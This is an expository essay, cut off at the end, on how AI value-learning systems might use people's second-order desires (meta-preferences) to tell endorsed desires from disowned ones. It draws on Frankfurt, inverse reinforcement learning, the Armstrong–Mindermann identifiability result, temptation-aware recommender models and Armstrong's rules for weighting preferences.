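# Using preferences about preferences in value learning to predict which desires people disown

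## Preferences about preferences, and machines that learn what people want

People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call second-order desires and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) more often call meta-preferences. For example, a woman might crave sweets but wish she did not, and love music and be glad that she does. Some AI researchers propose that a system should learn people's meta-preferences along with their ordinary desires, and use them to give those desires more weight, less weight or none. Such a system would stop trying to satisfy the woman's craving for sweets but keep trying to satisfy her love of music.

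Both likings are evolved tastes, meaning likings or cravings that people have because of how humans evolved. The usual explanation of the sweet tooth is that it led our ancestors to ripe fruit and other rich sources of energy when these were scarce. The origin of music is more disputed. Some researchers think natural selection favoured it, perhaps because singing together bound groups, and others think it is a by-product of abilities that evolved for hearing and speech. The liking for music counts as an evolved taste on either account, so the woman can't decide which likings to keep by asking whether they evolved. If she discarded everything that came from evolution, she would lose the music and her affection for her children along with the sweets, and if she kept all of it, she would still have the craving.

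An object-level preference is about the world or one's own experience, such as wanting a sweet or wanting to hear a song. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, or how to combine them. A person endorses a preference if she wants to keep it and have it count, and disowns it if she wants to be rid of it or wants it not to count. The woman's verdict is her judgement that one liking should stay and the other should go. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) find meta-preferences in conflicts between ordinary preferences, where people care which should win and what they would have to give up. Their examples include a person who has racist or sexist instincts he would rather not have, and a person who wants to be a particular sort of person even if he has to give something up.

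### Frankfurt's addicts

The standard philosophical account comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which you want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

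He separates these with the example of a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving felt like. The physician wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he might sensibly make sure that he couldn't. A machine that responded to this wish by fetching the drug would have completely misinterpreted it.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are three addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the desire to refrain, but he always gives in to the other. Frankfurt argues that by taking sides, the addict makes one desire more truly his own and withdraws from the other, so he can say without contradiction that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same physical addiction and perhaps the same conflict. He may reason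 cleverly about how to get the drug, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would work to renew the craving if it began to fade.

The addicts all take the drug, but they differ in what they think of wanting it. The woman is like an unwilling addict in her desire for sweets and somewhat like a willing addict in her love of music. If that love began to fade, she would want it back.

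Frankfurt does not require a second-order volition to be moral, or even well considered. A person may form this preference about his desires capriciously. So a system that learns meta-preferences learns what people think of their own desires, and those judgments may be foolish. Critics also asked why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire, and Frankfurt later amended his account in reply.

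Frankfurt's later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), bear more directly on what a machine should do with a disowned desire. Frankfurt rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that wanting something always gives a person at least a weak reason to pursue it. Having a desire, he writes, gives a person "a problem": whether to identify with it or dissociate himself from it. The desire gets some place in his priorities, however low, if he identifies with it, and none if he dissociates himself from it. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly, for no apparent reason, feels a desire to kill his son. He thinks it would be absurd to say that this father has a slight reason to kill his son, which his reasons against it outweigh.

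That seems right about the father. It is less convincing about sweets, since the woman may wish her craving gone and still think the pleasure of a slice of wedding cake has some value. Franklin and colleagues allow for this, arguing that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference and that the two have to be balanced. So even before anyone writes code, there is a dispute about whether disowning a desire deletes it or only reduces it.

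Frankfurt also observes in the lectures that people accept most of their desires without noticing. This makes it hard to collect their verdicts as data, because people may talk about the few desires that trouble them and not mention the many they are content with. The woman probably complains about sweets more often than she says she is glad to like music.

### Learning wants from choices

Value learning means building an AI system that infers what people want, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Nate Soares explained the motive in a technical report, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New report* (2015). A very capable machine will do what its makers programmed it to do, which could be a poor match for what they intended.

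Such a system usually learns a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and then tries to make that number as high as possible. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the work into two steps: learn a reward function from the user's feedback, then train a system to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, looks for a reward function that would make a person's observed actions sensible. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that this method assumes the person acts approximately optimally. If a woman eats six sweets every evening, a system that makes this assumption would infer that she wants about six sweets an evening and order more.

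Recommender systems, the software that decides what people see next on a social media site, already work roughly like this. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version of the score by which such a system might rank posts:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

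Here P is a predicted probability, and the first four terms estimate what the user will do. No term represents what she wishes she did not do. The clickbait penalty comes closest, but it reflects the platform's judgment of clickbait and applies equally to all users, including those who enjoy it and see no harm in it.

Inferring what people want from what they do can go wrong even without bad motives. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, who wants only to please, concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. The same inference might have been sound if the bowl had held salad.

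Their mathematical model divides the person into two parts. An impulsive part reacts to each item, and with probability *p* it moves her on to the next one before she thinks about it. Otherwise, a forward-looking part decides whether to continue. After each item, the forward-looking part still wants more with probability *q*; otherwise it has had enough. If she finds it worth starting, on average she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items and then consumes *p*/(1 − *p*) more that she does not want.

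Suppose the woman wants two sweets on average (*q* = 0.5) and *p* is 0.8. She eats six, four of them unwanted. A confectioner then makes the sweets more tempting, and *p* rises to 0.9. Once she starts, she can expect to eat eleven, and the five extra sweets are all unwanted. A system that treats consumption as satisfaction would score this as a great improvement. But if each sweet she wants adds 4 to the value of her evening and each sweet she eats subtracts 1, that value has fallen from 2 to −3. Once her forward-looking part foresees this, she will stop buying sweets altogether. The model thereby explains why, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people who publicly delete their accounts on online platforms are often among the heaviest users.

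The model treats the forward-looking part's preferences as the person's actual ones. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes a similar division, with one utility function (a score for how good each option is) for a user's true preferences and another for the choices she makes. Treating the forward-looking preferences as the true ones seems fair enough for sweets, but it is an assumption, and not a safe one in general. Franklin and colleagues point out that people can feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Someone who keeps abandoning her accounts to play the piano might well disown the desire to do the accounts. A system that learned meta-preferences would have to find out which desire she disowns, whereas a model with two selves has the answer built in.

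Designers have reasons not to rely on the seemingly obvious remedy of asking people. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave one AI agent a person's 13 earlier choices and another agent that person's written instructions. On average, the choices conveyed the person's preferences better, largely because people had trouble putting what they wanted into words. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 people said mattered to them in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 of those responses. The stated priorities were a poor guide to which concrete features people rated highly.

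These are good reasons to distrust what people say as a forecast of what they will choose, but weaker reasons to ignore it. A woman who says desserts do not matter to her and then rates every dessert highly may know herself badly, or she may be accurately reporting how she would like to be. The gap between her words and her ratings looks the same in both cases.

A system that has learned a meta-preference could leave the estimated reward unchanged and treat the meta-preference as a limit on its own conduct. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses meta-preferences this way, to restrict which courses of action are admissible, for instance how far a system may shift someone's beliefs or wants. The system could instead change the reward itself, so that satisfying a disowned desire, such as one for sweets, earns less reward or none. This is harder, because the system has to know which desires the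 person disowns and what she means by disowning them.

### What "he wants to quit" can mean

That meaning is less definite than the addict examples suggest. *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk on value learning by Charlie Steiner, gives three readings of the sentence "a smoker wants to quit". It might mean that he would take a pill that stopped him smoking, if offered one; that he has certain emotions and ways of talking connected with wanting to quit; or that, if he were training a superhuman AI, he would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner thinks these have no common essence. In his view, they form a pattern that people use to predict and describe one another, and nothing in the smoker's head determines which of them is the meta-preference.

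Guilt and talk of quitting often go together with willingness to take the pill, but they don't have to. A smoker who feels no guilt and never talks about quitting might take the pill tomorrow because cigarettes are expensive. Another might have talked about quitting for twenty years and feel wretched after every packet, yet refuse the pill because he wants to quit by his own effort. Franklin and colleagues call this kind of wish a preference-change preference, meaning a preference about how one's preferences are formed or altered.

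A smoker's preference about editing the code can differ from his preference about taking the pill. He might gladly take the pill but object to the edit, because he will still have the craving until the pill works, and a machine that gave it no weight would have no reason to spare him the misery of withdrawal. Another smoker, who enjoys a cigarette after dinner and means to go on enjoying it, would refuse the pill but might make the edit, because he does not want a powerful machine arranging the world around his habit. Steiner gives no figures on how often real smokers' preferences would differ in these ways.

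The choice of reading determines what a designer should measure. Using the pill means predicting a hypothetical choice, while using emotions and ways of talking means recording what the person says and feels. The edit is closest to what a value learner needs to know, since it concerns what the system should count, but the fewest people have thought about it. The woman might complain about her sweet tooth every Monday, refuse a pill because it would spoil birthday cake, and be happy for an automated shopping service to leave sweets off the list. A designer who had settled on the pill would record that she endorses the craving, even though she doesn't want it to count.

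One question is whether a system can predict, from what people do and say, which of their desires they would disown, including desires they have never stopped to judge. Another is whose judgement those predictions would reflect. Where a person's wishes conflict, or where the pill, the talk and the edit lead to different answers, the system needs a rule for choosing between them, and the designer will supply it if the woman has not.

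## Why behaviour alone cannot show which desires a person disowns

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, and a shopping or video service may hold years of it, but it does not show how a person feels about what he does. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in the 1970s that someone who watches a smoker light a cigarette cannot see whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feels ashamed of having bought another packet. Brown retells the example and finds the same problem in a social media feed, where a user skips one video and then stops at another for twelve seconds. The system records the same twelve seconds whether he likes such videos and wants more of them, thinks them a waste of time, is watching because he hates the video, or stopped because his wife started talking to him.

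A longer record would tell some of these people apart. The man whose wife interrupted him will probably skip the next video of that kind. But a man who watches hundreds of them contentedly can leave the same record as a man who watches hundreds and wishes he didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete description of what someone would do in every possible situation is compatible with any set of wants.

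### Eating cake and wanting to abstain

Their argument divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what she wants, here by scoring each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her reasoning, habits and lapses. Together they produce a policy, a rule for what she does in each situation. If *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy, the pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person when *p*(*R*) = *π*.

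Suppose the woman with the sweet tooth goes to a party, where somebody offers her cake and she eats it. At least four pairs fit:

| What she wants | How she turns wants into actions | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Eating cake is worth 1, abstaining 0 | Takes the action worth most | Eats |
| Eating cake is worth 0, abstaining 1 | Plans well, except when cake is within reach | Eats |
| Eating cake is worth −1, abstaining 0 | Takes the action worth least | Eats |
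| Nothing matters to her | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | Eats |

Watching a woman eat cake at party after party will not show whether she wants cake and plans well or wants to abstain and plans badly. If she then refuses cake at the office, an observer can suppose either that she does not want it there or that her self-control is better there. The difference matters for a system that has to find disowned desires, because it should serve her cake if the pull of the cake belongs in her reward function, but work around that pull if it is a fault in her planner.

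In general, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove this, take the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this theorem trivial, but it limits how far caution can protect a machine from serious error. Whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes it fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

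Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes neither behaviour nor the order of preferences, so it is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More observation would not resolve this ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy.

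### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists normally prefer simple hypotheses, which helps them rule out absurd ones, such as the idea that the woman always takes the action worth least. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that even a strong preference for simplicity would not lead a learner to a sensible hypothesis.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, a quantity called Kolmogorov complexity. Any pair that fits the woman contains her whole policy in some form, since running the planner on the reward function gives the policy back. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But three silly pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code:

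- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Under the second description, she is perfectly rational and wanted every lapse. A system that assumed this about everyone would never find a disowned desire.

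A further problem remains even if a programmer bans these three by hand. In the pair that seems most sensible for the woman, she wants company and health and has a weakness for sweets. The programmer could reverse the sign of every reward in that pair and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts. The new pair would produce the same behaviour, but in it she wants the opposite of everything she wanted in the sensible one. It takes only a few more symbols to write, so simplicity barely distinguishes the two.

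Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, arguing informally, that the sensible pair is considerably more complicated than the silly ones. A sensible pair has to specify how large each human failing is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to specify what is rational, which people disagree about between cultures, within them, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. The conjecture seems plausible, but the argument against simplicity does not need it, because even if it is false, the sensible pair is only about as simple as the silly ones.

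Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some language the sensible pair has the shortest program of all. But whoever picked that language would have built the answer into it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three silly pairs, but it should still allow other pairs that mix those three.

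### What people add when they judge each other

People nonetheless routinely distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. For example, when guests see the woman wince and take a third slice, they assume that a person who winces is doing something she would rather not do.

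Speaking is also behaviour, so the same argument applies to what a person says about her desires. "I wish I didn't like cake" may report a wish, or it may be a polite thing to say to a host who is on a diet. Treating it as a report requires a normative assumption, though a much better one than most. In 2016 Armstrong proposed that something should count as a bias only if the person regards it as a bias in herself. He and Mindermann were later wary of relying simply on people's assessments of themselves, since something as slight as the order of the questions can change them.

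Looking inside a person might help distinguish desires that produce the same behaviour. An appendix describes a poker player with a strong hand who decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that her opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. These reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, an engineer could check whether she had relied on the cards or on her opponent's manner. With a human brain, the engineer would first need to know what its internal states represented.

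### Assuming a particular weakness

In practice, designers pick a human failing and build it into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for temptation and false belief in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their opening example is a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats his choices as rational apart from random errors may predict them very well and still be wrong about what he values.

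They model temptation as hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, a person who discounts this way compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, he compares 100/31 ≈ 3.2 with 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day arrives, he changes his mind and takes the $100. This cannot happen to someone who discounts exponentially, for whom each further day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion.

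A person who discounts hyperbolically can be Naive, expecting to keep their present preferences, or Sophisticated, foreseeing that their preferences will change and planning around it. Evans and colleagues illustrate this on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was nearer. Beth, who is Sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation.

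In the model, each restaurant gives utility both on arrival and one step later. Suppose a doughnut gives 10 and then −10, and the café gives 2 and then 4. Alice starts five steps from the doughnut shop and eight from the café. At that distance, the doughnut is worth 10/6 − 10/7 ≈ 0.24 and the café 2/9 + 4/10 ≈ 0.62, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, three steps from the café, the doughnut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the café 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.3.

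The learning procedure runs this reasoning backwards. It considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs about which shops are open, strength of discounting and amount of random noise. Each agent is also Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting. The procedure then applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent) × P(agent)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable each agent was before anyone saw it act. It is flat over a limited range. The procedure's result for Alice's walk is that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

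In one example, an agent took three walks, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at a café. A model that ignores temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which accounts for temptation, gives a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the café, because the agent's long detour on the way there can be explained as an effort to avoid temptation.

### Checking the model against onlookers

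Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's own. In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, followed by either Alice's walk or Beth's. They scored four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth. The other explanations were that the agent wanted variety, or simply liked doughnuts or a long walk.

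Participants in the second experiment had no information about the agent's tastes or knowledge, and wrote explanations in their own words. Thirty-one explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's. The model's three leading kinds of explanation for each walk matched theirs, but temptation no longer ranked first. People and the model both gave more weight to a plain preference (perhaps Alice liked the second doughnut shop better) and to a false belief (perhaps Beth was heading for a noodle shop that she did not know had closed). So people inferred temptation mainly when they had already seen the agent's preferences in earlier walks.

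In the third experiment, 50 people saw three walks, two of which ended at the doughnut shop, and 54% of them judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%. The similarity is limited evidence that the model matches human judgement, because the 54% is a share of people while the 59% is a degree of confidence. The 54% also has a reported margin of 7 points either way, which includes an even split. Still, about half of the participants did not assume that the agent most valued what it chose most often.

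The model's agreement with onlookers is also a limited test, because Alice and Beth are figures on a map and nobody could ask them which desires they disown. If the model incorporates the onlookers' assumption that doughnuts are a temptation, its conclusions will match theirs whether or not the assumption is true of a particular walker. Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority. In later experiments, researchers put such questions to the users themselves.

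Even when the assumed failing is the right one, behaviour may reveal too little. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 for the benefit a step after that. At the start, the plan's discounted value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A Naive person joins and never exercises, while a Sophisticated person foresees this and does not join.

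A neighbour who would get no benefit from exercise doesn't join either. A system meant to help them both overcome impatience should encourage only the first person, but both stay at home. Skalse and Abate prove a more general and more worrying result. Even if an observer knows exactly how a person discounts and how likely she is to take each action, in nearly every environment of the kind they study, two reward functions will predict the same behaviour from her but different behaviour from someone who discounts differently. The observer therefore cannot work out what she would do without her impatience. Evans and colleagues can infer more, but only by adding the assumption that there are just a few kinds of reward, attached to restaurants.

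### Adding ratings to choices

*Recommendation and Temptation*, by Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, uses a second source of data. Each item has an enrichment value *u*, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value *v*, which is its immediate pull. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards:

Choice score = *λ*<sub>C</sub>*u* + (1 − *λ*<sub>C</sub>)*v*

Rating score = *λ*<sub>F</sub>*u* + (1 − *λ*<sub>F</sub>)*v*

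The key assumption is that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices (*λ*<sub>F</sub> > *λ*<sub>C</sub>). The reason given is that people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it.

If *λ*<sub>C</sub> = 0.25 and *λ*<sub>F</sub> = 0.75, a documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 has a choice score of 3.5 and a rating score of 6.5. A cat video with an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8 has a choice score of 6.5 and a rating score of 3.5. The user clicks on the cat video but gives the documentary more stars, and the system can calculate each video's enrichment and temptation from its two scores.

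But the same clicks and ratings also fit the opposite interpretation. If we swap enrichment and temptation for every item and replace each *λ* with 1 − *λ*, every score stays the same. Under this interpretation, she really wants the cat video, and the documentary's pull shows up mostly in her ratings, as it might for someone who gives stars to films she thinks she ought to admire. Only the assumption that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do rules this out, and although that assumption is reasonable for many people, the data cannot confirm it.

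The recommender then has to allow for what the user would otherwise be doing. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and later watched it on a 15-hour flight. Recommending the most enriching item is useless if the user won't watch it. So the recommender picks the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account the chance that the user will turn it down and do something else. It could offer a lively popular science programme to someone who might otherwise gamble online, or something dull enough that a student avoiding revision would go back to studying.

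The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. Their system produced more enrichment than systems that ranked items by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. When the alternatives off the platform were worse than the items on it, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, because it at least kept people away from the gambling. Their system also outperformed the others in a further test that used real film ratings from the MovieLens website. That site doesn't record which films people saw recommended and then chose, so the researchers simulated the choices, and they assumed that the ratings contained no temptation.

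Since the simulated users behaved according to the model, these tests show that the method works if people are as the model describes them, but not that real users would disown what the model labels temptation. Anwar and his co-authors deny that their design is paternalistic, arguing that any recommender has to choose which of a person's two selves to serve. They suggest letting users choose between their system and an ordinary one, and predict that users would always choose theirs. Offering that choice is a good idea, partly because the prediction might be wrong.

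### Inverting behaviour

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2023) use the title phrase as a general name for inferring a state of mind from behaviour. Their example is a "smart" pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more. The owner can't resist Doritos, and his compromise with himself is to buy only a few small bags. Because he finishes them quickly, the pantry replaces them with large bags, and then with more large bags.

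They compare the problem to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn the return time of a sound pulse into a distance only because they know from physics how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. More pulses would not make up for lacking that knowledge. Likewise, more data would help the pantry predict what its owner will eat, but the pantry would still need some psychology to work out what he wants.

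Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. Clicking on an article takes little thought, while reading it to the end or commenting on it takes more. If a kind of content gets many clicks but few comments, a designer should be suspicious of the clicks. They also suggest surveying a small sample of people and extending the answers to others like them. The survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that 18-year-old athletes mostly do not.

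The researchers' best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. The feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of another race, even after the researchers allowed for how interested the user was in the content. When asked directly, users valued posts from friends of their own race and of other races about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same bias, and in a laboratory version time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Here it seems safe to assume that the deliberate choice reflects what people really want, since most would be dismayed to learn that their scrolling had led the feed to discriminate by race.

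This is still an assumption. In a footnote, they define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and add that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, whatever that may mean. They also acknowledge that automatic responses, once practised, can be better than deliberate ones. Their advice about the Doritos, that the pantry should allow for several possible motives, is modest and probably right. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, turn similar caution into a rule. Their recommender suggests an outing only if it will probably be worth the journey, and otherwise may make no suggestion. They tested the rule on simulated travellers, and it does not try to distinguish temptations from other wants.

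### Recent work on hidden biases

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, shows how little a comparison between two options can reveal. In this model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

*η* + *β*Δ

where Δ is how much better the option is on full consideration, *β* is how much attention the person gives to the difference, and *η* is a default tendency, such as a habit. Suppose the woman picks the biscuit over the apple 62% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5. She may mildly prefer biscuits and be paying attention (*η* = 0, *β* = 1, Δ = 0.5). She may strongly prefer them and hardly be thinking about it (*η* = 0, *β* = 0.1, Δ = 5). Or she may prefer the apple on reflection and have a habit that outweighs the preference (*η* = 1.5, *β* = 1, Δ = −1). Xing proves that no quantity of such choices separates these cases without further assumptions.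 Other measurements can help: in a study of perceptual comparisons, response times carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. Xing defines full consideration, however, as "the evaluation the principal wants the human to apply", the principal being whoever the system works for. That may not be the woman.

A system could also experiment on people instead of only watching them. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users whose beliefs are distorted because they play down bad news and cling to what they first thought. It finds that an observer cannot recover their preferences from actions alone, but that changing the rewards and watching the response can expose some biases of this kind. This is progress, but it relies on a model that already specifies what a bias looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because the observer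 in it already knows what the person would do under every possible intervention.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues more generously assume that a person may still be learning to act well and will improve. They prove that, under this assumption, some methods can recover the person's preferences in some cases, but no method can in others. The assumption fits a beginner at chess, whose early blunders soon disappear. It fits the woman poorly because her craving may last all her life, and a lapse that keeps recurring looks like a preference.

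### A man who likes his impulses

A retired accountant who is tired of having planned every hour of his working life sets out for a vegetarian café, smells doughnuts and goes into the doughnut shop instead, delighted that he can. If he disowns any desire, it is the desire to stick to the plan. Evans and colleagues' model would probably classify him as a Naive agent who prefers the café. If he later gave the café more stars because he has long respected healthy eating, *Recommendation and Temptation* would count the doughnut as a temptation. A recommender built on either model might send him by a route that avoids the doughnut shop.

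Watching the accountant for longer would not reveal the mistake in any of these models, because a man who regretted every doughnut could take the same walks. Each model treats a different pattern as a failing (impatience, a gap between clicks and star ratings, or a lack of thought), and its designer chose that pattern before observing his behaviour.

Some behaviour seems to show what a person thinks of a desire. In an experiment that Brown describes, people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. This is hard to explain unless many of them disliked how much they used their phones. A system could reasonably take such limits as evidence of a disowned desire, and would often be right.

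Inferring that people disown a desire because they take precautions against acting on it would also sometimes be wrong. Frankfurt's physician, who wants the craving but not the drug, would lock the drugs away as carefully as any unwilling addict, yet he would be disappointed if the craving went away. An addict who has given up hope of stopping may lock nothing away, though he hates the desire as much as ever.

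## Weighing desires by how far a person endorses them

Suppose a system has learned that a woman craves sweets and wishes she did not. It still needs a rule for how much the craving should count. Frankfurt's later view gives the craving no place among her priorities. Franklin and colleagues would instead balance it against the wish, which requires numbers and a way to combine them.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed three such rules between 2016 and 2019. This comparison of them uses made-up weights on a scale from 0 to 100. The woman's craving for sweets and her love of music each get 60, while her wish not to crave sweets and her gladness at loving music each get 40. Because the two likings start out equal, any difference between them at the end comes from what she thinks of them.

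### Letting the higher level win

In *Learning (meta-)preferences* (2016), Armstrong starts from human failings that do not look like true preferences plus random error. For example, people put off tasks they would generally rather get on with, and an addict may want to stay addicted, though before he started he would have wanted never to start.

Armstrong's remedy begins with a person's revealed preferences, meaning the wants that her choices suggest, and corrects them:

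Reward function = revealed preferences + bias term

Some online copies of Armstrong's posts have lost their displayed equations, so this formula and the 2018 ones below are reconstructed from the surrounding text.

The person's own higher-order preferences determine the bias term. For Armstrong, this term covers influences on her decisions that she would rather not have, such as prejudice or worry, and properties that she wants her decisions to have but that they lack, such as day-to-day consistency. He admits that these two categories overlap, since inconsistency over time can also be described as an unwanted influence of the date.

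Some of the influences people disown may be artefacts of the model. Human choices are too inconsistent for any sensible reward function to fit them all, so a system built to fit one anyway will need ridiculous theories. In Armstrong's example, it might infer that the position of Venus affects how much someone enjoys a cigarette, an influence the smoker would disown but never had.

Armstrong considered weighing preferences against meta-preferences but could not see how the weighting would work, so he assumed that higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. For the woman, the bias term cancels the whole craving, reducing it to 0. Her love of music stays at 60. Being glad of it protects it from correction but does not increase it, because the bias term only makes corrections.

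Higher-order preferences take precedence at every level, so a third-order preference can preserve a desire that a second-order preference would remove. Armstrong illustrates this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie when the choice was apple or blueberry. When the waitress came back to say there was also cherry, he switched to blueberry. Most people would not want their own decisions to work this way, and would agree that an option they won't take should not affect their choice. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake violates the same principle, because she would switch to a smaller piece if somebody removed the largest. She can reasonably have a third-order preference that lets her manners override the principle.

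Strict precedence ignores how strong a meta-preference is. If the woman's wish to be free of her craving had a weight of 1 instead of 40, the craving would still end at 0. Someone with a faint, inherited feeling that enjoyment is a bit shameful would lose every pleasure he has. Armstrong saw a version of this problem. He wrote that a desire to stop procrastinating is good, but not if it reduces imagination too much. He suggested that a third-order preference for imagination could overrule part of the desire to stop procrastinating, but that helps only people who have the third-order preference. He also sensibly wanted the system to stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly about, but it can't do that without some measure of their strength.

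### Bacon, slimness and not caring

Armstrong gave up strict precedence in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018). He wanted a rule that covered everything a person values, even if it was ugly. In his view, people looking for elegant answers had either ignored most human values, as hedonic utilitarianism does by counting only pleasure and suffering, or analysed a tiny part of them very thoroughly, as in the many papers on the trolley problem. He aimed for an adequate rule, meaning one that does not lead to disaster as judged by the person's current values, and that lets any strong value or meta-value strongly influence the result unless her other values point strongly the other way.

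The system considers every statement of value that the person might agree with. It gives each statement *v* a weight *w*(*v*), from 0 to 100, for how far she accepts it. It also estimates *θ*(*v*, *R*), from −1 to 1, for how far the statement endorses or disowns a reward *R*. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply and add:

Combined reward = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> [Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *w*(*v*) *θ*(*v*, *R*)] *R*

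Armstrong's example is a man who likes bacon and wants to keep slim. Always indulging gives a bacon reward *R*<sub>b</sub> of 1 and a slimness reward *R*<sub>s</sub> of 0, and never indulging gives the reverse. The system can infer that he holds both values because he sometimes eats bacon, feels ashamed afterwards, and takes precautions against eating more. Armstrong notes that interpreting shame this way requires a normative assumption.

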